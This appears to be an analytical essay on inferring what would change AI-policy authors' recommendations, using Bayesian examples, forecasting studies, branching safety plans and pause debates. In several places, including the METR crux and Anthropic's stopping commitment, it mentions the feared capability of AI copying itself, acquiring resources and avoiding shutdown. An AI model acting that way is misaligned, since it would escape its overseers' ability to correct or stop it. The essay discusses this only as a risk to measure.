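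Many policies fit more than one strategy, so a reader may not be able to tell from one policy which strategy its author supports. Martin and colleagues say export controls could be part of both strategic advantage and a global moratorium. A month after they listed Anthropic as a supporter of cooperative development, its CEO, Dario Amodei, published his case for controls on chip exports to China.

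### What the table leaves out

Martin and colleagues also assumed that a person using the map starts out roughly indifferent between the three strategies. They call this unrealistic, but did it to isolate the effects of timelines and alignment difficulty. They explain that someone who expects a race to cause a war should still dislike strategic advantage, but less so if alignment is easy and AI is close. The map therefore shows how a forecast shifts a person's preferences, and their final recommendation also depends on the preferences they started with.

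Suppose, using invented scores, that the forecast "easy alignment, four years to go" adds 3 points to strategic advantage, 1 to cooperative development and none to a moratorium. An adviser who starts with no preference among the three will recommend strategic advantage. A second adviser has the same forecast but starts by taking 5 points off strategic advantage because of the danger of war. That leaves it at −2, so this adviser recommends cooperative development. A reader who inferred the second adviser's forecast from that advice would wrongly conclude that the adviser expects AI to arrive later.

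The starting preference reflects answers to many other questions. Martin and colleagues list nine that affect the choice, including how fast AI technology will spread, whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, whether regulators will address the main risks, and whether clear warnings would persuade anyone to slow down. If each had only a yes or no answer, there would be 512 combinations for every cell of the map. Most of these probably make no difference to the advice, but one or two answers can reverse it.

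Several commenters on the article raised beliefs of this kind. One objected that the map treats each forecast as certain, and argued that even a modest chance that alignment is hard makes a moratorium better, because misalignment would do much more harm than delay. Someone replying on behalf of the article agreed that allowing for uncertainty would probably favour a moratorium more often, but warned that a half-successful one could be the worst outcome, since careful developers might lose their lead to reckless ones. Another commenter thought that no moratorium could work unless a totalitarian world government controlled personal computers, and that limits on large training runs would gain a year or two at most. Someone else answered that controlling chips would be harder than controlling pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine used to make methamphetamine, but that similar methods would work.

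An example with invented numbers shows how much these beliefs matter. Three advisers all expect transformative AI in four years, and all give an 80 percent chance that alignment is easy and a 20 percent chance that it is very hard. If alignment is easy, winning a race is worth 10 and losing it is worth −40, while a halt is worth 6 if it holds and −30 if it breaks down. If alignment is very hard, a race ends in disaster whoever wins, which is worth −100. A halt is worth 0 if it holds and ends in the same disaster if it breaks down.

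| Adviser's other beliefs | Score for a race | Score for a halt | Recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| We would win a race, and a halt would hold | −12 | 4.8 | Halt |
| We would win a race, and a halt has a 50% chance of holding | −12 | −19.6 | Race |
| We have a 50% chance of winning, and a halt has a 50% chance of holding | −32 | −19.6 | Halt |

For the adviser in the first row, racing scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 and halting scores 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. This adviser thinks alignment is probably easy, a forecast for which the map favours a race, but racing is the better choice only if the chance of very hard alignment is below about 4 percent. The adviser in the second row wants to race and would switch to a halt only if they came to think it had at least a 66 percent chance of holding. The adviser in the third row is just as doubtful that a halt would hold, but prefers one because racing looks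 so risky.

The score for winning leaves out a further disagreement. The commenter who objected to treating forecasts as certain also asked whether AGI controlled by the United States, or by the head of an American company, was any more likely to lead to a good future than AGI controlled by China. The reply was yes, but that this was not the main argument for strategic advantage. The more important question was whether one central project, whoever ran it, would be safer than letting dangerous AI spread to many people. Refuting the claim about American control would therefore not refute the main argument for the strategy.

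In another discussion, one person guessed that beliefs about the alignment problem explain about 90 percent of the differences between people's AI strategies. Another replied that people who agree about alignment still disagree enormously, mostly about what different groups would accept, how conflicts would develop, and whether organisations would keep their promises about safety. Neither offered data, but the three advisers above agree completely about alignment, which shows that the second claim is at least possible.

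### Values and candour

This method assumes that the reader knows the author's values, which is seldom true. People who share a forecast can want opposite policies because they value outcomes differently. Martin and colleagues are unusually open about their values. Their first priority is to avoid extinction and futures in which suffering outweighs flourishing. Their next priorities are to avoid permanent authoritarian rule, avoid any unnecessary permanent commitment to one set of values, even good ones, and keep moral progress possible.

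Even so, a ranking does not show how much of one good its authors would give up for another. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point and raise the chance of permanent authoritarian rule by twenty points. If Martin and colleagues always put avoiding extinction first, they would have to accept it. But they describe their priorities as heuristics for weighing such risks against each other, so they might well reject the policy.

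The premise that authors say what they think is also doubtful. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear. Noah Smith, who writes an economics newsletter, quotes him in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). Some people do state such fears publicly, though. Smith also quotes a researcher who agreed with Coxon and publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

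Critics have made a similar complaint about responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. They say many safety advocates praised these policies in public while privately believing that, in a saner world, all work on AGI would stop. If so, a mild recommendation is weak evidence of mild beliefs, because someone very worried might also make it if they thought a stronger demand would fail. An author who calls for a complete halt is less likely to be toning down their views. They might instead be exaggerating to get attention, and Coxon felt he had to deny that the industry's fears are a "marketing stunt".

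### Recommendations without a single crux

Even a reader who knew everything an author believes and values couldn't identify the author's crux if there wasn't one.

A robust recommendation may have no crux among the questions that people are debating. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three ways to govern AI internationally: a non-proliferation regime, a regime based on verification, and an international monopoly. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible, but that a variety of policies would be very worthwhile under all three. Suppose a research programme has a net value of 3 points under non-proliferation, 7 under verification and 2 under a monopoly. Its expected value is between 2 and 7 whatever probabilities someone gives to the three regimes, so revising those probabilities would not lead them to oppose the research.

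People may still overlook the one crux for the research, the belief that it would succeed, because everyone in the debate agrees on it. If the person came to believe that the programme would produce only a fifth of the expected results, its benefits would fall to 1, 1.8 and 0.8, all less than it costs, and their advice could change.

The AI Futures Project's support for weight security is robust in much the same way. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* considers four policies on openness, which range from publishing almost all AI research to banning any research that needs a lot of computing power. All four require, as a baseline, protecting the weights against foreign states. The group prefers openness because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects, but it could change its mind about that and still want the weights protected.

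When someone has two sufficient reasons for a recommendation, neither reason is a crux by itself. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose calls her opposition to a global pause "disjunctive". She doubts that anyone could establish a pause that did what its advocates want. She also thinks that even a pause that worked would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny too likely.

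Suppose an adviser with both of these beliefs gives a failed attempt at a pause a score of −5 and no attempt a score of 0 (the numbers are again invented). The adviser thinks a pause has a 10 percent chance of working and, because of the risk of tyranny, gives a successful one a score of −20. The table shows what happens if the adviser changes one belief or both.

| Chance that a pause works | Value of a pause that works | Score for attempting one |
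|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20 | −6.5 |
| 90% | −20 | −18.5 |
| 10% | +30 | −1.5 |
| 90% | +30 | +26.5 |

Convincing this adviser that a pause is achievable would strengthen their opposition to it, because an effective pause is what they fear most. Easing their fear of tyranny would weaken the opposition but not end it. The adviser would support a pause only if both beliefs changed.

One piece of evidence might still change both beliefs. If engineers invented a way to verify training runs without revealing what else people do with their computers, a pause would be easier to enforce and would need less surveillance. A reader who asked about each belief separately would miss this possibility and conclude that nothing could change the adviser's mind.

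### Whether an intelligence explosion is a crux

People can argue for years about a belief that isn't a crux for many of them. Much of the argument over AI in late 2026 was about whether an intelligence explosion was near. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Smith writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about this, and that he increasingly doubts it is the right discussion to have.

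Smith summarises the evidence on both sides. The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September that AI could automate only short stretches of AI research, that this research has diminishing returns, that faster progress would need exponentially more chips and money, and that there was no sign of acceleration. The last point has not held up. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and confirmed an acceleration that began in late 2025, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of it. Patel expects the same pattern in AI research as in mathematics, where AI quickly overtook people because it could check its answers and practise thousands of times.

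Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely, but they accept that progress has sped up. They argue that each step forward has taken more resources than the one before, and they estimate that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Evidence of acceleration therefore won't change their forecast, but evidence that each step was taking fewer resources might.

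Whether the explosion is a crux for someone's policy is a separate question. Two weeks after his essay, Smith introduced *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026) by calling the subject the "most pressing and important issue facing our species". He fears that people will use AI to design pathogens far deadlier than natural ones. An AI could help with that without improving itself. If this is his main concern, an explosion is probably not a crux for his biosecurity advice. He would want protection against engineered diseases either way, though perhaps sooner if he expected an explosion. Naam, who argued that no explosion was imminent, joined him to discuss the same danger.

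The same belief can be a crux for one policy and irrelevant to another. A person might want to stop companies from automating AI research only if they think an intelligence explosion is likely, but want laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA either way. Anyone asking whether the intelligence explosion is that person's crux therefore needs to specify a policy.

Support for regulating AI self-improvement does not necessarily show that someone expects an intelligence explosion. Commenting on a chart in which Anthropic showed how much of its work AI had automated, Narayanan wrote that he did not think the chart implied an explosion was anywhere close. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because nobody can specify much of their work clearly enough to hand it over. Yet he thinks fully automated self-improvement is arguably a better target for regulation than the size of training runs,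 because the human bottleneck gives people a chance to oversee what AI is doing, and a closed loop in which AI builds its own successors could remove that chance.

### What a recommendation can show

None of this makes recommendations uninformative. They change the odds between explanations, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

P(camp | recommendation) = P(recommendation | camp) × P(camp) / P(recommendation)

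Bayes' rule gives the probability that an author belongs to a camp, given what they recommend. It equals the share of that camp who would make the recommendation, times the probability that the author belongs to the camp before the recommendation is considered, divided by the overall probability that an author would make it.

This example uses invented figures for three camps. One wants to race to lead in AI, another wants a verified slowdown, and the third expects gradual change and prefers ordinary regulation. A reader initially thinks an author is equally likely to belong to each. The author then recommends strong security for model weights, which 90 percent of the race camp, 90 percent of the slowdown camp and 60 percent of the gradual camp support. Later the author recommends publishing everything about AI research except the weights. Only 5 percent of the race camp agree, compared with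 70 percent of the slowdown camp and 40 percent of the gradual camp.

| Camp | At first | Share that supports weight security | After learning this | Share that would publish everything except the weights | After learning both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to lead | 33.3% | 0.9 | 37.5% | 0.05 | 5% |
| Verified slowdown | 33.3% | 0.9 | 37.5% | 0.7 | 69% |
| Gradual change | 33.3% | 0.6 | 25% | 0.4 | 26% |

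Support for weight security barely changes how likely each camp is, and it leaves the race and slowdown camps equally likely. The recommendation on publishing nearly rules out the race camp, because a member of the slowdown camp is 14 times as likely to make it as a member of the race camp. A member of the slowdown camp is only 1.75 times as likely to make it as a member of the gradual camp, so the gradual camp is still a serious possibility.

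A recommendation reveals most about the beliefs behind it when few people outside one camp would make it. This is often true of specific design details. Almost anyone might recommend protecting the weights, but a limit on how fast data can leave an otherwise open research centre makes sense only to someone who wants outsiders to see the research and still fears theft of the weights.

Recommendations that go against their authors' interests are informative for the same reason. Suppose that 98 percent of chip company executives who think exports to China are safe would argue for freer exports, and so would 70 percent of those who secretly think exports are dangerous, since their companies profit from exports either way. An executive's argument for freer exports then raises the odds that the executive thinks they are safe by a factor of only 1.4. An argument for tighter controls raises the odds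 that the executive thinks exports are dangerous by a factor of 15, because 30 percent of the worried executives would make it and only 2 percent of the others. Readers may disagree about whether a recommendation goes against its author's interests, though. Some see Anthropic's support for regulation as a sacrifice, and others see it as a way to burden smaller competitors.

The starting odds matter too. If 60 percent of the people who write AI plans were in the race camp, 30 percent in the gradual camp and 10 percent in the slowdown camp, the same two recommendations would make the gradual camp the most likely, at 44 percent, followed by the slowdown camp at 39 percent.

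### When several recommendations count as one

The final column of the table relies on multiplying the rates of support for the two recommendations. In the gradual camp, for example, the share who support both is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This is correct only if, within each camp, people who support one recommendation are no more likely than others to support the other.

The assumption is probably false here. Someone who would publish everything except the weights presumably wants to protect the weights, so the second recommendation almost implies the first. If it fully implies it, all 40 percent of the gradual camp who support publication also support weight security, and the reader should use the publication rates alone. The probabilities are then about 4 percent for the race camp, 61 percent for the slowdown camp and 35 percent for the gradual camp. Counting weight security separately overstated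 the slowdown camp's probability by 8 percentage points.

Longer lists make the error worse. A plan might have five recommendations, each 1.5 times as common in the slowdown camp as in the gradual camp. If they were independent, together they would multiply the odds that the author is in the slowdown camp by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. If the author copied all five from a think tank's list, they reflect a single decision and multiply the odds by only 1.5. Recommendations are also not independent when an author slants a whole document to please one audience, or when members of a coalition trade support for each other's favourite items.

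An omission can also be informative if the author had reason to mention the missing policy. Suppose that 80 percent of plans from the slowdown camp include a treaty with China, compared with 10 percent from the race camp and 20 percent from the gradual camp. If the author in the example wrote a long plan for international AI policy without mentioning a treaty, the chance that they belong to the slowdown camp would fall from 61 to 28 percent, and the gradual camp would become the most likely at 63 percent. The same omission from a short article on computer security would barely change these chances.

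Placing authors in a camp does not reveal their cruxes either, because members of a camp can have different reasons for the same unusual idea. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes more openness about companies' internal models mainly to weaken the incentive to race. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls for publishing research mainly to help governments and companies make better decisions, and secondarily to prevent abuses of power. Evidence that openness did nothing to slow the race would seriously damage the case for internal model transparency, but the AI Futures Project would still have its two main reasons for publishing research.

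A distinctive recommendation may also matter less to its author than it seems to. Few other groups have proposed publishing nearly all AI research, so the idea makes the AI Futures Project's work easy to recognise. But when a commenter on *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* doubted that companies or governments would ever accept it, one of the plan's authors replied that it was not "load bearing" and that the plan could also work with less openness.

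## Methods for finding out what would change a plan

Asking an author in a comment thread can show whether one idea matters to them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, took a more systematic approach. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would bring their views closer. The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

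### Opponents looking for cruxes together

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, FRI recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters" (highly skilled general forecasters). The other eleven were concerned about AI, and most were safety researchers or generalists who knew the field well. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

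Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls. On each call they summarised each other's views and looked for possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Together with FRI, they came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the best 33 into precise questions, and everyone spent about ten minutes on each question. FRI then chose a few for an hour's work.

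For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. FRI used these estimates to calculate two scores. The "value of information" measures how much the answer would change one person's forecast on average, and the "value of discrimination" measures how much it would change the gap between two people's forecasts.

The gap between the two groups barely changed during the study. The median sceptic's forecast of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI, not to the sceptics' arguments.

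One of the best cruxes was whether the evaluation group METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap between them by about 5 percent on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The mathematics of forecasting makes it hard for near-term questions to do better. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they would make after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose two people both give an event a 50 percent chance. If the event would bring their forecasts ten points closer, then they must move ten points further apart if it doesn't happen. A question can therefore narrow the gap on average only if the two people also disagree about how likely each answer is. In FRI's 2022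 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters often agreed about the next few years while disagreeing about extinction.

Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave AI a 30 percent chance of causing extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, not far below the concerned group's 40 percent.

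### Forecast cruxes and policy cruxes

FRI looked for beliefs that would change a forecast, which may not be the beliefs that would change a policy. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a good question for each group. The examples are about different events, each with a 20 percent chance of happening.

| Participant | Chance of catastrophe now | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
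| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

Suppose both participants would support strict regulation only if they put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. The concerned participant would then stop supporting it if their event happened, and the sceptic would oppose it whatever happened. If their threshold were 0.5 percent instead, the concerned participant would support regulation even if their event happened and their estimate fell by 19 points. The sceptic would stop supporting it if their event didn't happen, because their estimate would fall by 0.6 points, to below the threshold.

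One of the sceptics similarly thought that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance, since both were "too damn high". Agreeing on the forecast would have done little to change this person's advice.

FRI's scores also give little weight to unlikely events, however alarming. If an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would raise a sceptic's forecast from 1 percent to 60 percent, it changes the forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points on average, even though it might be the event that should trigger emergency measures.

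*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the journal article on the project. A study of policy cruxes could use almost the same procedure, but would also have to ask participants what they would recommend after each answer.

### Plans with several branches

Some authors volunteer this information by saying what they would recommend in different circumstances. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out a series of plans that require less and less political will. The table shows the four plans named in the title.

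| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time gained for safety work | What they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, working together | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and develop AI slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Use the American lead for a concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then quickly hand over to AI systems |
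| D | A small team inside a company | Less than in Plan C | Spend a little computing power on reducing the risk |

Plan A shows that Greenblatt would rather have ten years of safety work, though someone who saw only Plan C might conclude that Greenblatt thinks a few months is enough. The choice between the plans depends on how much governments and companies are willing to do, so new evidence about that should change the recommendation even if Greenblatt's view of the technology stays the same.

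Greenblatt later worked on two of these branches. In July 2026 he and five members of the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*. He and one of those co-authors, Thomas Larsen, also drafted a roadmap for a responsible company in a Plan C world. According to *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the draft includes many notes on which decisions should change if events don't go as they expect. Someone who read the two documents separately might think Greenblatt had changed his mind.

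The wording of a condition matters a lot. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave an interview in a personal capacity in November 2026. He said that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, he advises AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal the technology, and the companies would then find it too risky to slow down even if their models became dangerous.

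On Patel's account, Christiano might support resuming the work once security was good enough. But *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the same interview as a call to pause until both security and alignment are much better. If the companies made it impossible tomorrow to steal their weights and research secrets, the pause could end under Patel's version but would continue under Mowshowitz's.

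Conditions can also explain a disagreement between two authors. Lifland thinks that Amodei expects a slowdown within the United States to be enough to make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a deal with China is probably necessary. With a two-year lead, the United States could slow down alone if one year of safety work were enough, but not if the work took eight. To predict whether Lifland would give up on a treaty, a reader can look at how long alignment seems likely to take and how far ahead the United States is.

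A branching plan shows only the cruxes its author chose to include. Greenblatt's plans vary with political will, so a reader can't learn from them whether he would still want a ten-year slowdown if alignment turned out to be easy. It may also be hard to tell whether a condition holds. If two governments sign a weak agreement, one reader could think there is enough political will for Plan A, while another thinks there is only enough for Plan B.

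Other authors try not to depend on any one forecast. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND recommends the United States keep its options open on the way to superintelligence, for example by developing technology that could verify an agreement if the country ever wanted one. This may be sensible advice, but a reader can infer little from it about which future RAND's researchers expect. Mowshowitz wants plans to work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it assumes a crisis in 2027 and has no fallback.

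### What happened when the AI 2027 authors changed their forecasts

Readers can also wait for an author's beliefs to change and see whether the advice changes too. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) are good subjects because they have published many dated forecasts, but they have no clear starting recommendation. They wrote in *AI 2027* that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation".

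When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. The title gives the year they thought most likely, which was earlier than the date by which they thought AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving. By November 2025, when Asterisk published their joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033.

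Kokotajlo and Lifland had both changed their forecasts by much more in the past. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median as roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was about 2060 in 2021 and 2032 by the end of 2024. Some of the early figures are reconstructions, and one of Kokotajlo's is for a "point of no return", not AGI.

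Forecasts then began to shorten again. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

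The big change came in November, after METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4 percent. The group now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

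| Date | Forecast | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 | None in *AI 2027* |
| November 2025 | AGI medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 | Alignment research, audits, transparency and other measures shared with Narayanan and Kapoor |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo's AGI median December 2030, Lifland's January 2035 | Prepare for AGI and superintelligence to arrive soon |
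| July and August 2026 | Slightly shorter than in the spring | An international slowdown, and tentative proposals to regulate the pace of American AI |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers likely in 2027 | Urgently pause or substantially slow down, ideally across the industry, then reach an international agreement |
| December 2026 | No new forecast | Pause as soon as possible and negotiate with China |

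When the forecasts lengthened in 2025, the advice to prepare stayed the same. The group said in January that it still believed, as it had in April 2025, that superintelligence might come soon and that society should be ready. But this advice is so general that almost any forecast under a century would support it.

The group also called for a slowdown months before its forecasts shortened sharply in November, so the shorter forecasts can't have been its original reason. The call became more urgent in November. Lifland and colleagues wrote that if AI able to replace the best researchers was coming in 2027, it was "incredibly urgent" to act, because companies were not on track to align it and China could probably steal the recipe for training it. Different timelines would therefore seem to change when the group wants to pause, but probably not whether it wants a slowdown at all.

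### Other reasons for a change of advice

Even this conclusion is uncertain, because the politics had also changed. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that on a Saturday in September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed. An industry-wide pause was therefore a more realistic request in November than in July, and the AI Futures Project might have asked for one that autumn even if its forecasts had stayed the same.

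People may also change their minds well before they announce it. Mowshowitz thought many people who shortened their timelines after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If some of them had privately changed their minds in the summer, comparing their advice before and after November would miss the effect.

Advice that stays the same may be robust, or it may be sticky, meaning that the author would defend it whatever the evidence. To tell which, a reader needs evidence that ought to reverse the advice by the author's own reasoning. The November news did not provide that test, because shorter timelines strengthen the case for slowing down. The longer timelines of 2025 were a better test, but the authors still thought AGI might arrive soon and had not yet published Plan A.

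Suppose someone wants a pause whenever the chance of AI taking over AI research within two years is above 20 percent. Moving their estimate from 40 to 70 percent, or back, will not change their recommendation. The AI Futures Project's call for an immediate pause will face a harder test if 2027 ends without AI that can replace the best researchers. Good evidence that a year of work could solve alignment would be an even harder test, because it would undermine Lifland's reason for needing China.

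Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind is less useful here. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, introducing the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, he advised the United States to stop antagonising China if it would need a global treaty. To show that his new forecast led to this advice, a reader would need to know what he recommended on China before the summer. The advice also depends on whether a treaty is necessary, and someone who expected these advances much later could still think it was.

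Patel has made it fairly clear what would change his forecast. His comparison with mathematics depends on AI research also having clear measures of success. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he considered the objection that progress depends on good data and on measures that an AI can't cheat, and that these are the hard part. He answered partly with a study in which he and his colleagues compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating artificial examples, which is work that AI researchers do. If it turned out that AI couldn't learn to do this work, Patel would presumably expect progress to take longer.

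The changes in Patel's and *AI 2027*'s forecasts were also not independent. Both relied on METR's report, and Patel thanks Larsen for working with him on significant parts of the essay. If METR overestimated the acceleration, both timelines are too short.

### Changing the numbers in a model

An author can put beliefs into a model and vary each one to see what happens, without waiting for the beliefs themselves to change. The AI Futures Project does this for forecasts with its AI Futures Model, which anyone can explore online. Kokotajlo and Lifland enter different numbers and get different dates. In the original version, the predicted date of the automated coder depended on how quickly the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain that people disagree about whether this growth will speed up, which can lead to "vastly different predictions".

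In November the group kept only the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of the acceleration. In the median one, AI could replace the best researchers by February 2027. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The choice between these methods wouldn't change a plan that needs five years, because all the dates are too early. It might change the plan of a company that could finish its safety work by the end of 2027, because only the later dates would leave enough time.

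The model's results are easy to misread. The website used to show the dates from Lifland's numbers by default, and the AI Futures Project says several newspapers reported them as Kokotajlo's view. The project has since made Kokotajlo's numbers the default. Lifland doesn't fully accept the dates from his own numbers. In January 2026 he expected the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model's date, and AI better than top experts at almost everything about a year and a half earlier than the model's date. He thought the model left out some ways AI would speed up its own development, such as automating hardware research.

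The AI Futures Model produces dates, not advice. To find out which input changes a recommendation, an author also has to enter values, as Jones did in his model of growth and extinction. Here is a simpler example with invented numbers. An adviser recommends a one-year pause if

t × d × r × L > C

where t is the chance that AI takes over AI research in the next two years, d is the chance that this leads to disaster, r is the share of that risk that a pause would remove, L is the loss from a disaster and C is the cost of pausing. With the numbers in the table, the left side is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 36. This is more than the cost of 10, so the adviser wants to pause.

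| Input | Adviser's number | The advice changes if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI takes over AI research (t) | 60% | Below about 17% |
| Chance that this leads to disaster (d) | 30% | Below about 8% |
| Share of the risk that a pause removes (r) | 20% | Below about 6% |
| Loss from a disaster (L) | 1,000 | Below about 280 |
| Cost of a pause (C) | 10 | Above 36 |

The adviser has to judge how far each number might realistically move. If t could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent, it isn't a crux. If a pause might remove as little as 2 percent of the risk, r is a crux, and the adviser should find out what researchers would do during a pause. The last two rows are value judgements, so no forecast can settle them.

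Changing one number at a time can make a recommendation look more robust than it is. If any one of the first four inputs is halved, the left side falls to 18 and the adviser still wants to pause, but if any two are halved, it falls to 9 and the adviser no longer does. Someone who moderately doubts two inputs could therefore oppose the pause without strongly disagreeing about any of them.

A model can't show the effect of something it leaves out. This one leaves out the possibility that another country would overtake the United States during the pause, which for some people is the main objection. An author can also keep adjusting the numbers until the answer matches what they already wanted to recommend.

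### Reasons found afterwards

That last problem affects the other methods too. People may settle on a policy because it suits their friends, their employer or their temperament, and only then look for reasons. They may also give whatever reasons they think will persuade their audience. If so, their stated cruxes won't predict what they do when the evidence changes, and they may have written even a detailed conditional plan to defend a decision they had already made.

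FRI's results give some grounds for this worry. Rosenberg and colleagues were struck by how little thoughtful people converged after so many hours, and suggest that motivated reasoning or hard-to-explain worldviews may matter more than explicit arguments. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants trust their peers' reasoning and would take a change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, though it might also mean that people follow the crowd.

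A partial answer is to ask people to commit in writing before the evidence arrives. Someone who has written "I will oppose a pause if X happens by 2028" can still give a different account later, but readers can see the change. The AI Futures Project's dated forecasts work this way. The group has moved them both earlier and later, and when progress in 2026 was much faster than its model had predicted, the group couldn't plausibly claim to have expected it.

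Some commitments are much easier to check than others. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But Anthropic would be the judge of whether its own belief had changed. Outsiders could more easily enforce a commitment to stop if METR found that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown, because METR would make the finding.

People can still commit to conditions they never expect to be met. They may also have good reasons to break a commitment, such as learning something they hadn't thought of when they made it. Outsiders can then at least ask what they learned. Because Anthropic had published its safety pledges, the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* could accuse it of weakening them, and Anthropic had to defend the change in public or leave the accusation unanswered.
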